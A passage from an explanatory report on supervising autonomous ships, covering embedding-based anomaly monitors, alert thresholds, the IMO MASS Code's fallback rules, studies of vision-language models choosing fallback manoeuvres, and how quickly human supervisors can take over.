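The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 if they point in the same direction and is close to 0 if they have little in common. A scene that exactly matches an earlier one therefore scores 0. Sinha and colleagues left out the "1 −" and used the negative of the maximum, which ranks scenes in the same order.

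To set the threshold, developers score each stored scene against all the others and choose the value that 95% of the scores fall below. Christensen and colleagues got 0.2375 for their harbour images. Suppose the closest match to a view of a ferry quay has a cosine of 0.91. The score is 0.09, which is below the threshold, so the ship raises no alert. If the quay is on fire and the closest match has a cosine of 0.70, the score is 0.30 and the ship raises an alert.

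The score measures only how unfamiliar a scene is, so the monitor also needs the slower model to assess whether it is dangerous. In one of Sinha and colleagues' drone flights, a computer keyboard lay on the ground near the landing site. The drone had not encountered one there before, and the fast monitor flagged it. The slower model then classified the keyboard as harmless, and the drone landed as planned. The fast check took about a twentieth of a second on the drone's own computer, while step-by-step reasoning by GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took about 19 seconds. Newer models may well be faster, but the vehicle still has to do something safe while it waits for the result.

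In simulated car journeys, Sinha and colleagues found that converting each picture into a sentence first helped a monitor avoid false alarms in new places. Vectors made directly from images gave false alarms on 5% of normal scenes when the stored images covered the same routes, but on 57% when the routes were new. Image vectors capture what a place looks like as well as what is happening there, so the monitor treated an ordinary street in an unknown district as abnormal. A ship arriving at a new port could have the same problem. The best text-based monitor caught 95% of the anomalies with 5% false alarms, but the researchers gave it correct lists of the objects in view, which a real camera system would not always produce.

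The sentence can also leave out important details. If the model describes the diving scene as "a small boat at anchor near a buoy" without mentioning the flag, the vector won't represent the flag either. The ship has encountered many small boats at anchor, so the score will be low.

### How well it works on ships

There is little evidence from ships. In an appendix to their harbour study, Christensen and colleagues stored vectors for 1,000 normal images from a public collection of ship photographs. They tested the monitor on 100 other normal images from the same collection and on ten images they had edited to show hazards, including a dock on fire, sheets of ice and floating containers. The monitor detected all ten hazards and raised a false alarm on about 4% of the normal images. The software processed an image every one to two seconds.

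Catching all ten hazards is encouraging, but a monitor that catches only three hazards in four would still catch all ten about one time in 18. The three hazards they name are also conspicuous and would probably dominate any one-sentence description of the scene, while a small flag might not. The authors describe the test as small and the hazards as synthetic. They knew of no earlier work on unusual scenes in a ship's own cameras, and no larger test of this kind appears to have followed.

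False alarms are the bigger practical problem. At one image every one to two seconds, a 4% rate means 72 to 144 false alarms an hour if every flagged image raises an alarm. Successive images look much alike, so the alarms would come in clusters, and a designer could require several unusual images in a row. That delays the alarm by a few seconds, while a ship at 12 knots travels about six metres each second. But to keep false alarms to one in 100 hours at one image per second, only one image in 360,000 could trigger one. Setting a threshold that strict would require hundreds of hours of recordings from the ship's own route, not just 1,000 stored images.

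*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes software that measures how close a scene is to danger rather than how far it is from normal. The software starts with around ten broad kinds of danger, such as being near people or high temperatures. It treats a scene as unsafe if its description is closer to one of these than nearly all known safe descriptions are. This could reduce alarms about harmless unfamiliar objects like the keyboard, but the software might miss a hazard unlike anything on the list.

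One test of the method, for autonomous boats, used invented written descriptions and no images. With the best embedding model, the method recognised 97% of dangerous descriptions and accepted 97% of safe ones. With another model, the figures were 78% and 66%. When the single word "Safe" replaced the list of dangers, the method did little better than chance. Results this sensitive to the set-up do not carry over from one ship to another, so each developer would need test scenes from their own waters.

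### Why most alerts will be false

Even a much better monitor would produce mostly false alerts, because truly unfamiliar situations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a ship meets one such situation per 1,000 hours, and that its monitor detects 90% of them and raises one false alert per 100 hours. In 1,000 hours, the supervisor would receive an average of 0.9 real alerts and 10 false ones, so about 8% of the alerts would be real.

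If the developer lowers the threshold, the monitor reacts to smaller differences from past experience, so it misses fewer hazards but raises more false alerts. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. The table compares three settings, again with invented numbers.

| Threshold | Real situations detected | False alerts | Alerts per 1,000 hours | Share of alerts that are real | Real situations missed per 10,000 hours |
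|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | One per 10 hours | 101 | 1% | 0.1 |
| Medium | 90% | One per 100 hours | 10.9 | 8% | 1 |
| High | 60% | One per 1,000 hours | 1.6 | 38% | 4 |

The low threshold looks safest if the supervisor investigates every alert, but someone who has dealt with a hundred false alerts in a row may start to dismiss them. If the supervisor dismissed four alerts in ten without looking, the low threshold would lead to action in only 59% of real situations, slightly fewer than the high threshold with a supervisor who investigates every alert. The best threshold therefore depends on how supervisors respond to the alerts, so a developer cannot find it by testing the software alone.

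The slower model can help by sorting the alerts first. In a written test about air taxis, Sinha and colleagues found that GPT-4, reasoning step by step, called for a safety response to 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. If a ship's model did equally well, the medium setting would produce about 1.8 alerts per 1,000 hours, 44% of them real, but the ship would miss 20% of real situations instead of 10%. Current models are considerably stronger than GPT-4, so the results may be better today, but someone would have to measure them at sea.

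The acceptable number of false alerts also depends on what an alert does. Ten in 1,000 hours may be too many if each one stops the ship in a busy channel, but even 100 might be acceptable if each one only slows the ship a little and shows the supervisor a picture.

### The Code's rules on alerts

IMO deals with alerts in chapter 13 of the Code, which builds on its existing standard for alerts on ships' bridges. The chapter gives examples of events that should produce an alert:

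- The ship enters a fallback state, or recognises that it needs to.
- The ship leaves its operational envelope but cannot enter a fallback state.
- Equipment fails in a way that affects the ship's autonomous or remote functions or makes operation much riskier, for instance by removing a backup.
- A critical system "exceeds or is about to exceed" its operational design domain.
- Something goes wrong at the remote operations centre, such as a power or software failure.

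A ship can detect that it is about to exceed its limits for wind or visibility by following the trend. It may get no such warning of an unfamiliar scene, which can appear from behind a headland within seconds.

Other provisions are meant to keep alerts manageable. If practicable, one situation should cause no more than one alert, and the system should be able to minimise the number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. Each alert should give the operator enough information to understand the consequences and decide what to do. A sound should direct the operator to the display for the function concerned, and the master should receive alerts at all times. A workstation that covers several ships should group alerts by ship and let the operator pass some to a colleague.

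The chapter sets no maximum false-alert rate or minimum detection rate, and paragraph 8.3.2.2 does not clearly call for a monitor like the one Sinha and colleagues propose. If a design document defines the domain by wind, waves, visibility and area, a ship can determine whether it is inside by checking those four conditions. An encounter with the boat flying the diving flag would pass all four checks. An approving authority could close this gap by asking for the document to include a further condition, that the scene resembles those in which the system has already worked. The authority and the developer would then have to agree on how to score that resemblance, what threshold to set and how many misses to accept.

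### When the ship does not notice

In a silent failure, the ship leaves its domain without detecting it. It raises no alert and enters no fallback state, and the supervisor's screen looks normal. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists five scenarios for a remotely supervised ship. The system detects the hazard in three of them, only the operator detects it in the fourth, and the fifth is a missed or latent hazard.

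The Code calls for remote operators to know when conditions deviate from the operational envelope, but after a silent failure the ship's own monitor cannot alert them. The supervisor may happen to be looking at the right camera, though Murray and colleagues' doubts about long, quiet watches apply here. The crew of the diving boat or a port's traffic controllers may also notice and can call on the radio, if a person is listening.

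Another option is a second, independent monitor. IMO wants an independent function or a human operator to be able to continuously supervise the system that monitors a ship's stability, and to detect failures or degraded performance. The navigation chapter of IMO's Code has no equivalent provision, although under the software principles elsewhere in the Code, operators should be able to verify the system's behaviour at any time.

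It is easy to overestimate how independent two monitors are. If each misses 10% of hazards for unrelated reasons, together they miss only 1%. But if they share a camera, and half of each monitor's misses occur because the images are too coarse, together they miss just over 5%. A second monitor is more useful if it relies on different information, such as the movements of surrounding traffic. If every other vessel detours around water that the navigation system classifies as empty, their crews may have information that the system lacks.

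Missed hazards can also make the monitor worse. Suppose a ship passes the divers without incident, and the company later adds that day's images to its store of normal scenes. The next boat with a diving flag will then look more familiar and score lower. Before the company adds images, somebody should check them for hazards that the ship passed by luck. The Code only requires logged data to be kept for 30 days, so time for this check is limited unless the company stores the images for longer.

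A company can reduce the harm from undetected failures by setting a lower speed and wider passing distances wherever small boats, swimmers or improvised signs are common. At 6 knots instead of 12, a ship takes twice as long to reach a diver it has not noticed, which gives the diver, the people in the dive boat and the supervisor more time to react.

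## What the ship does while it waits for a human

After the ship raises an alert, the supervisor has to notice it, look at the scene, work out what is wrong and take the controls. Until then, the ship keeps moving with only its navigation system in control, in a situation that the system may have just flagged as one it cannot handle.

### Fallback states in the Code

Section 8.4 of the MASS Code partly addresses this problem with the fallback states introduced earlier. Designers should specify, in testable terms, what triggers each state, how the ship enters it and how it recovers. The ship should be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and for as long as it stays there.

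IMO wants the ship's response to avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. A risk assessment should show that the fallback state keeps the situation from getting worse, and being in that state should not create an "intolerable risk". Depending on the assessment, a ship may also need more than one independent fallback state at any time. Independence matters because a ship whose thrusters have failed cannot use them to hold position.

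The record attached to a ship's safety certificate has a table for its fallback states, with columns for the entry conditions and the response. If there are several states, the record should also give any order in which the ship tries them. The Code leaves the table empty for the designers to fill in. They might choose from states like these:

| Fallback state | Where it suits | What can go wrong |
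|---|---|---|
| Slow down and stay on the route | Open water, with most sensors working | The hazard is on the route |
| Hold position with thrusters | Sheltered water, with no need to keep a channel clear | Wind or current overpowers the thrusters |
| Stop the engine and drift | Deep water with few ships | The ship drifts towards shallows or traffic |
| Anchor | Moderate depth and a seabed that holds the anchor | The anchor drags or hits a cable |
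| Follow a previously checked track to a waiting area | Familiar waters with reliable positioning | Something new is blocking the track |

One of the Code's design principles describes a fallback state as continuing to operate "at a reduced performance level", so the ship does not have to stop. This description fits the first row of the table.

The ship may have to stay in its fallback state for hours. If it loses communication after a security incident, it should be able to stay safe in that state until secure communication and control return. Its engines and electrical systems should support the fallback states and tolerate a lost connection, and its anchoring equipment should work autonomously or remotely.

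### Why stopping can be dangerous

For automated cars, the usual fallback is to stop. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), a paper on remotely operated road vehicles, cites an engineering standard that defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition. It adds that this condition is not a safe state if the remaining risk is above the accepted level. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway would not be in a safe state.

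It is hard to stop a ship or keep it stable. Ships have no brakes, and a cargo ship at full speed may need up to 15 times its own length to stop, even with its engine full astern. For a ship 130 metres long, that is nearly two kilometres. A rudder needs water flowing past it, so an ordinary ship becomes harder to steer as it slows down. Once it has stopped, the wind can turn it sideways.

A ship that stops to wait will drift with the current. In a current of two knots it moves about 60 metres a minute, so it would reach a sandbank 500 metres downstream in roughly eight minutes. Some ships can hold position with thrusters that push in any direction, but many cargo ships have only one propeller, one rudder and perhaps a small thruster at the bow. Anchoring works only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed is suitable.

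Stopping can also create problems with other ships. Under the collision regulations, a ship that stops without anchoring is still under way, so it generally keeps its duty to give way. IMO states that an autonomous ship has no privilege over conventional ships, so it cannot expect others to make room while it waits for a supervisor. If the autonomous ship is the stand-on ship, an abrupt stop may put it where the other ship's officer had planned to go.

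Christensen and colleagues give the same reason for not relying on stopping: it may be impossible or add risk. Instead, they propose the short, cautious movement mentioned earlier, which they call a fallback manoeuvre. The ship carries it out in its fallback state until the supervisor takes control or the alert clears, and the voyage plan stays the same.

It is not entirely clear whether this design meets the Code. The researchers worked from a 2024 draft, and the adopted text still calls for predefined and testable actions. In their design, engineers fix the kinds of movement the ship may make, but a machine-learning model picks one of them when the alert comes. An authority could test the limits on speed and distance quite thoroughly, but it could test the model's choices only on a sample of scenes, which brings back the original problem with rare situations.

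### How Semantic Lookout chooses a manoeuvre

Christensen and colleagues built their system, Semantic Lookout, for a five-metre research boat with four steerable thrusters. The boat can therefore hold position, which makes "do nothing" a much more realistic option than it would be for most cargo ships. The system also assumes that the boat is at rest when the alert comes.

The monitor described in the previous section is meant to raise the alert. Semantic Lookout then works through these steps:

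1. It takes one image from the forward camera, and image-recognition software labels every pixel as water or not water.
2. It generates short, straight paths that fan out from the bow, and uses the camera's known position and optics to calculate where each path would appear in the image.
3. It discards every path that leaves the water or comes within 40 pixels of anything that is not water.
4. From the remaining paths it selects up to 15 that are well spread out, numbers them and draws them on the image. The number 0 stands for holding position.
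5. It sends the image to a vision-language model with instructions to choose one number, and to prefer 0 if uncertain. The model also describes what it sees, why that matters and what the boat should do, in at most 15 words each.
6. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot, or holds position, until the operator takes over or the alert clears.

Steps 1 and 3 can be written in symbols. Let **u** be a pixel in the image, and let W(**u**) equal 1 if the software labels it as water and 0 if it does not. The clearance of a pixel is its distance to the nearest pixel **q** that is not water:

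D(**u**) = min |**u** − **q**|, taken over all **q** with W(**q**) = 0

The software checks a series of points **u**ₖ along each path, and keeps the path only if every visible point satisfies both conditions:

W(**u**ₖ) = 1 and D(**u**ₖ) ≥ 40

Suppose the points on one path have clearances of 85, 60, 44 and 37 pixels. All four are on water, but the last is too close to something else, so the software discards the path.

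A margin in pixels is only a rough substitute for a margin in metres, because distant objects look smaller. If the camera had a focal length of 1,000 pixels, 40 pixels would correspond to four metres at a distance of 100 metres, but only 40 centimetres at ten metres. The boat is 2.8 metres wide, so it would hit a pontoon 40 centimetres from the middle of its path. The researchers accept that the margin matters most at short range, and they expect a finished system to use sensors that measure distance, such as radar.

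The language model can choose only from paths that have passed the geometric test, so a bad answer from it cannot steer the boat into a quay, provided the water labels are right. It is sensible to leave that test to conventional software rather than the model.

The boat also holds position if the model takes too long, returns an error or answers in the wrong format, or if no path passes the test. In each case the system notifies the remote operations centre. In some experiments, the researchers asked the model three times and required at least two identical answers. Answers of 7, 7 and 11 select path 7, but with 7, 8 and 11 the boat holds position. The rule ignores how similar the paths are, so the boat would hold even if 7 and 8 ran almost side by side.

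### Describing the hazard

The first two experiments used 40 harbour scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The diving flags and the people in the water were real. The researchers used AI to add the fires and warning signs to pictures from the boat, since a real fire would have been dangerous to stage.

The first experiment tested whether models could describe the danger. A second language model compared each description with an answer written by people and gave it an awareness score between 0 and 1. Half of the score was for recognising the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for suggesting a suitable action. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in about six seconds, while GPT-5, on its highest reasoning setting, scored 0.87 in about 60 seconds.

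| Hazard | GPT-4.1, about 6 seconds | GPT-5 (high), about 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Warning sign | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Person in the water | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Diving flag | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| All scenes | 0.83 | 0.87 |

The extra time seems to have helped very little. Each overall score has a margin of error of about 0.06, and GPT-5 reached the same 0.87 on a medium setting in half the time. A ship that is still moving would probably do better with the faster answer.

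The average combines very different results for different hazards. Both models recognised nearly every fire, but they often missed the diving flag or took it for a buoy or other harmless marker. The flag was small and hung on a blue buoy, which is unusual. Other models did worse, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.07 on these scenes. These misses matter because the flag is one of the hazards that are supposed to justify such a system.

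Some of the wrong descriptions also sounded reasonable. When a model missed the hazard, it sometimes still recommended slowing down and keeping clear, which is decent advice near almost anything. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 for its suggested actions around diving flags but only 0.48 for recognising the flags. General caution may be enough to protect a diver close to the flag, but it doesn't specify how wide a berth to give or account for somebody surfacing on the far side.

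The scoring also has a weakness, because the judge was a version of GPT-5 and the highest scores went to models from the same company. The judge was not told which company had made each model, but it might still have given higher scores to answers phrased like its own.

### Choosing a path

In the second experiment, at least 11 people looked at each image, where the options were to follow one of the numbered paths or hold position. They marked every option they considered acceptable and picked the best one. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it. The researchers then compared the choices of 21 model settings with those of simple rules that ignore what the scene means.

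The best setting, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, chose an acceptable option in 68% of the scenes. Always holding position was acceptable in 45%, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 50%. Choosing the path with the most clearance from obstacles was acceptable in only 30%, so staying away from visible objects is not enough in these scenes.

With only 40 scenes, these figures are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the model is 52% to 80%, while the intervals for the two rules are 31% to 60% and 35% to 65%. The overlap does not rule out a real advantage for the model, particularly since every method faced the same scenes, but the model's lead over keeping to starboard is only seven scenes.

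The 68% is probably also slightly too high, because it is the best of 21 results on one set of images. GPT-5 reached only 58% with medium reasoning effort and 55% with high effort. There is no obvious reason for longer reasoning to make the choices worse, so part of the difference may be luck. The best setting's score also fell from 68% to 59% when the researchers reworded the instructions to encourage the model to move whenever a path was clearly safe.

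The results also vary by hazard. The table shows, for each hazard, the number of scenes out of ten in which each method made an acceptable choice.

| Hazard | Images | GPT-5 (low) | Hold position | Keep to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diving flag | Real | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water | Real | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Fire | AI-edited | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Warning sign | AI-edited | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Keeping to starboard was acceptable in 14 of the 20 real scenes, and the model's choice was acceptable in 11. In the 20 edited scenes, the model's choice was acceptable most often, in 16, followed by holding position in 13. The model did not beat both simple rules on the real hazards, but it had the advantage of doing reasonably well on all four, while each rule failed badly on one.

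This is an advantage, since no one can know in advance which rule will suit an unfamiliar situation. Keeping to starboard also does less well when the standard is the best option rather than an acceptable one. It was among the raters' best choices in only one of the 20 real scenes, while the model's choice was among them in six. Still, a company that wanted to use this system for diving flags would need much stronger evidence than six acceptable choices out of ten.

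Christensen and colleagues conclude that describing a hazard is easier for the models than choosing a path. The clearest case is GPT-4.1, which had one of the better awareness scores but made acceptable choices in just 45% of the scenes. Always holding position would have given the same result, both overall and for each of the four hazards, so GPT-4.1 probably held position nearly every time. A model can evidently write "keep well clear of the flag" without being able to pick a line that does so from 15 drawn on a picture.

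The two scores are not directly comparable, however, because a vague description could earn half marks, while a path was marked only as acceptable or not. The available paths were also all straight and led forward, so a boat that should have backed away could only hold position.

The people judging the paths saw a single flat image, as the model did, so some may have misjudged distances or missed the flag themselves. If a rater found none of the options acceptable, the researchers counted that as a vote for holding position, which may have made the simplest rule look slightly better than it was.

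### The fire scenes and the trial on the water

The third experiment measured distance instead of opinion. The researchers marked the position of the fire in each of the ten fire scenes and simulated the boat's movement at one knot. If **h** is the position of the fire, **x**₀ the boat's starting point and **x**₆₀ its position after 60 seconds, the distance gained is

Δd = |**x**₆₀ − **h**| − |**x**₀ − **h**|

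When the model chose the action, the boat moved an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire. Keeping its course brought it 4.3 metres closer and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer, while holding position left the distance unchanged.

The boat moves in the right direction, but not far. At one knot, a boat can cover about 31 metres in a minute. The boat gained 19.5 metres in one scene but an average of only 1.7 in the other nine. During the first ten seconds, it moved 0.3 metres closer on average. An extra three or four metres would not help much if a burning vessel exploded. The simulation also left out drifting smoke, which may be the greater danger to a boat that stays downwind.

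In the fourth experiment, the researchers ran the whole sequence five times with the real boat in a sheltered harbour, again using a diving flag on a buoy as the hazard. They raised the alert by hand, so the runs did not test whether the boat would have noticed the flag. In all five runs, GPT-5 then chose a path, the boat began to follow it, and an operator ashore took control and brought the boat to a dock. In the run the researchers describe in detail, the model recognised the flag, mentioned possible divers and chose a path down the middle of the channel.

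The model took about 30 seconds to choose a fallback manoeuvre. That is acceptable for a small boat at rest, but a container ship at 12 knots would travel about 185 metres before the manoeuvre began. A ship under way therefore needs a first response that does not depend on the model, such as slowing down where traffic allows. The researchers recommend starting with a model that answers in under ten seconds, repeating the assessment as the scene changes, and using a slower model only if there is time.

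Their own version made its assessment once, from an image taken at the moment of the alert, and kept to the path it chose. If a kayak had crossed that path during the 30-second wait, the choice would have stayed the same. The operator could have intervened, but the manoeuvre is meant to keep the boat safe until the operator is ready.

The boat also needed an internet connection to reach the models, which ran on their developers' computers. If the ship loses its connection, it loses both the supervisor and the model meant to stand in for the supervisor, and can only hold position. The researchers want to test smaller models that could run on board. Onboard models seem close to essential for a large ship, because a lost connection is one of the situations in which the Code expects a fallback state to work.

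### Later tests with language models at sea

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones are now available. No later study appears to have repeated the path test with the newer models, so it is unknown whether they still miss the diving flag. But several groups have tested language models on related problems at sea.

*WaterVideoQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark of questions about videos filmed on waterways. In one example, two boats are meeting head-on, and an ordinary vision-language model recommends slowing down and waiting for the other boat to pass. But the collision regulations require a turn to starboard, and the other boat's skipper will be expecting one. The researchers' own system, NaviMind, looks up the relevant rule before it answers. In another example, it uses European flags in the picture to work out which buoyage system applies and therefore which side of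 the channel the green buoys mark. An officer might reason the same way, but the benchmark scores answers to questions, and describing was already the easier half of the task for Christensen and colleagues' models.

In *CORALL* (2026), Agyei and Sarhadi let a language model make the decisions in the 22 Imazu encounters, the standard test set mentioned earlier. The model receives navigation data and measures of risk, identifies the type of encounter, decides what to do and explains why. A separate layer of software steers the ship. Their timings on a hardware test rig suggest that cheap processors are fast enough for real-time use, which is encouraging for ships that cannot count on an internet connection. However, the encounters are all of familiar kinds, and the model cannot detect a flag because it works only from positions and risk figures.

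*Language-Grounded Semantic Target Navigation for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (2026) deals with harbour boats that have to turn a destination given in words into a position they can steer to. This ability could eventually let a supervisor or a port's traffic controller tell a waiting ship where to go. The paper does not test whether the ship can choose a safe place for itself.

*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review from November and the most recent assessment, finds that current methods of scene understanding, especially those based on vision-language models, are still insufficient in poor visibility. It calls for tests that measure whether a model follows the collision regulations, ranks risks correctly, stays consistent from one moment to the next and answers in time, as well as whether it answers questions correctly. The proposed test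 conditions include dense haze, heavy rain, glare at night and failed sensors. Christensen and colleagues left such conditions out of their study, although a ship may well need a fallback manoeuvre most in them.

### If the software reads the scene better than the supervisor

Between the alert and the takeover, no person is ready to act, so the model only has to do better than holding position or following a fixed rule. Limited evidence suggests that it does, and that evidence is strongest for a small, slow boat in daylight.

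Once the supervisor is ready, taking over could make matters worse if the software has understood the scene better than they have. Christensen and colleagues' results cannot show whether models understand scenes that well, because a model that noticed a danger most of the raters had missed would lose marks for acting on it. A fairer test would use scenes in which the testers know the facts, such as exactly where the divers are. Officers and models would get the same pictures and the same time, and the testers would measure how close each brought the ship to a diver.

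Even if a model won such a test, the supervisor could still get information that is not in the picture. They could call the dive boat and ask how many people are in the water, or call the port and learn that the sign on the barge is left over from last week. Software may learn to make these calls too, and Christensen and colleagues list radio communication as a possible future response. For now, the supervisor's advantage may come more from being able to ask people than from interpreting images better.

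Some decisions also commit the ship for much longer than a fallback manoeuvre does. If a person is in the water, the raters could reasonably disagree about whether to stop nearby or steer away. Acting cautiously for a minute leaves both options open, at least if the person can stay afloat. After that, somebody has to decide whether the ship will attempt a rescue. Under the Code, the ship should have a plan that enables the master to give assistance. A better vision model would help the master find the person, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk to accept for the ship and any crew on board.

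People can also make some of the decisions before the voyage, with a chart and local knowledge and no alarm sounding. They can rule out stopping in a narrow channel and mark places where the ship may anchor. This gives them a form of control that does not depend on anyone's reactions, but they must foresee the kinds of place and traffic the ship will meet, though not the particular hazard.

A better model could also make automation bias worse. If it mistakes a diving flag for a harmless buoy, it gives the supervisor a confident explanation of why there is no danger. A supervisor who has seen the software be right a hundred times has good reason to believe that explanation.

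How much the supervisor can contribute depends on how long the fallback state remains safe. If the ship can anchor, the supervisor may have hours to make calls and wake the master. If it is drifting towards a sandbank 500 metres away, they have about eight minutes, including the time needed to get the ship moving again. If a fast ship cannot safely slow down, they may have less time than the model needs to choose a path.

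## How quickly a supervisor can take over, and of how many ships

Once a ship raises an alert, the supervisor has a limited time in which to act and still prevent harm. In that time they have to notice the alert, reach the controls, understand the situation, decide what to do and give a command. The ship then needs time to respond. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* finds that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in emergencies and changes of control, when time is usually shortest.

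### The time budget as a distance

Two ships meeting head-on, each travelling at 15 knots, approach one another at 30 knots, or about 15 metres per second. The distance between them shrinks by 310 metres in 20 seconds, 930 metres in a minute and 4.6 kilometres in five minutes.

Let d be the distance to the hazard at the moment of the alert, v the speed at which the ship approaches it, and s the time the ship needs to get clear after a command. The time budget is then

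B = d/v − s

The supervisor succeeds only if the stages up to the command take less than B in total. Suppose the alert comes when the two ships are three nautical miles apart and will meet in six minutes. If the supervised ship takes 90 seconds to turn far enough out of the way, the supervisor has four and a half minutes to give the command. The 90 seconds is an assumption for this example. A loaded tanker would probably need longer, and a small ferry with thrusters would need very little time.

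A fallback manoeuvre that safely slows the ship gives the supervisor more time to take over. A late alert leaves less time because the ship is already closer to the hazard, and if that time runs out before the alert comes, even a very quick supervisor will be too late.

### At the console or in a cabin

Estimates of how long a supervisor needs to take over range from about 20 seconds to many minutes, mostly because they assume the person starts in different places. The low figure comes from earlier experiments, which put a safe change of control at around 20 seconds or more. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues point out in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* that those experiments assume the person is already in the control room.

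Wróbel and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners about being called to the bridge from elsewhere on the ship. They argue that, to a master resting in a cabin, an ordinary ship is a bit like an autonomous one. It sails without the master's input until something goes wrong, and then the master has to get to the bridge, find out what is happening and take charge. The comparison suits designs such as the ore carrier with an unattended bridge, where somebody elsewhere on board would be alerted and come to the bridge.

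The masters estimated that they needed 2.9 minutes on average to reach the bridge and understand the situation in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. Nine of the 47 gave five minutes for an emergency. The longest answers were ten minutes for an emergency and 30 for a routine call. Experience made almost no difference to the estimates.

The table applies these times to the two ships above, with four and a half minutes available. It adds one minute to each time for deciding and giving the command.

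| Person taking over | Time until ready to decide | Distance the ships close meanwhile | Time left after deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor at the console | 20 seconds | 310 m | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| Average master, emergency call | 2.9 minutes | 2.7 km | 36 seconds |
| Master who needs five minutes | 5 minutes | 4.6 km | None (90 seconds too late) |
| Slowest master, emergency call | 10 minutes | More than the whole distance | None (the ships have already met) |

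A company that designed for the average master would leave a margin of about half a minute in this encounter, but its design would fail for at least nine of the 47 masters.

Wróbel and colleagues also asked masters about their most recent and most stressful calls. In the most recent, the masters took an average of 3.2 minutes and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful, they took 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. They took about as long when they had less time, probably because masters come to the bridge as quickly as they can whenever they are called and learn how urgent the matter is only on arrival. These figures are averages, so some individual calls may still have come too late. Collision avoidance was the most common reason for the most stressful calls, and the researchers suspect that junior officers sometimes waited too long before asking for help.

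These times are recollections, not measurements. The questionnaire went out through shipping companies and seafarers' associations, so the response rate is unknown, and only 37 masters answered every question. The times also include the walk to the bridge, which a supervisor sitting in a remote operations centre doesn't have to make.

In another respect the survey may be too optimistic about autonomous ships. A master arriving on an ordinary bridge finds an officer who can explain the problem, but on an empty bridge the master would have only the equipment's alarms and messages. Of the 37 masters who described their most stressful call, 27 said the officer's handover was effective. Only 18 said the same of the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment, and 11 called them ineffective.

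### An experiment in a simulated canal

The best experimental evidence comes from a simulator study in Trondheim, Norway. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated vessels from shore. Each participant faced a handover, in which the automation detected the problem and passed control to them, and a takeover, in which they had to detect the problem and take control unprompted.

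The study tested five factors: whether participants were gamers or navigators, how long they had been watching, how many vessels they supervised, how much time they had, and whether they had a decision support system. Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels, had little time or had no decision support. Neither group did better overall. Longer monitoring affected boredom but had little effect on performance.

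*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) gives more detail on what appears to be the same experiment. The two papers share several authors, the number of participants and all five factors, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

The simulated vessel was milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry that crosses a 100-metre canal at 3 knots. In the test, the ferry correctly stops to let a small boat pass, but this leaves it in the path of a second boat approaching at about 5 knots. The second boat starts either 20 or 60 seconds away (roughly 50 or 150 metres) and hits the ferry if the participant does nothing.

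Cheng and colleagues tested how each factor affected the time participants took to switch the ferry to manual control. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the factor had no effect, so a small value is evidence of an effect.

| Factor | Conditions compared | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Below 0.0001 |
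| Warning from the system | On or off | 0.007 |
| Task complexity | One ferry in light traffic, or three in heavy traffic | 0.035 |
| Monitoring time | 5 or 30 minutes | 0.16 |
| Background | Gamer or licensed navigator | 0.99 |

With 60 seconds, every participant took control before the collision. With 20 seconds, whether they did so depended heavily on the other conditions. The next table shows the share of trials in which participants took control in time.

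| 20 seconds available | With warning | Without warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries | 75% | 0% |

Twenty seconds was enough time for people to take over if they were supervising one ferry and received a warning, at least in this canal. Without a warning, people supervising three ferries had to check each one for danger and work out which one to take over, and nobody did this in time. Participants with three ferries also had fifteen other boats to watch, while those with one ferry had fewer than ten, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of supervising more ferries from the effect of busier water.

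All the percentages are multiples of 25%, which suggests very few trials in each condition. If four people out of four succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as about 47%, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures of 0% and 100%.

### Taking control in time is not enough

Pressing the button before the collision is a low standard, so Cheng and colleagues also checked whether both boats were still more than about 15 metres away (the combined length of the ferry and one boat) when participants pressed it. By their model, participants met both standards 69% of the time with 60 seconds available and 20% of the time with 20 seconds.

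Ten trials ended in a collision before the participant took control, and three more ended in one afterwards. Cheng and colleagues rated only 12% of the manual steering as adequate. Their criteria were strict, since the participant had to keep both boats at a distance throughout and report having had a plan and followed it. Still, a supervisor can clearly take control in time and then steer badly.

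The human errors the researchers identify follow the stages of the time budget. An operator may fail to watch the screens, fail to detect the danger, miss the alarm, press the button late, misjudge the risk, choose a poor plan or steer clumsily. The experiment could not measure all of these errors. The researchers required participants to keep watching and made sure they could see and hear the warnings, whereas an operator in a real centre might be away from the screens when a boat appears.

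The ferry is also small, slow and quick to respond, so the human can use almost the whole minute. On a large ship, the response time s could take up most of it. The 60-second result is encouraging for city ferries but does not show that a minute is enough at sea.

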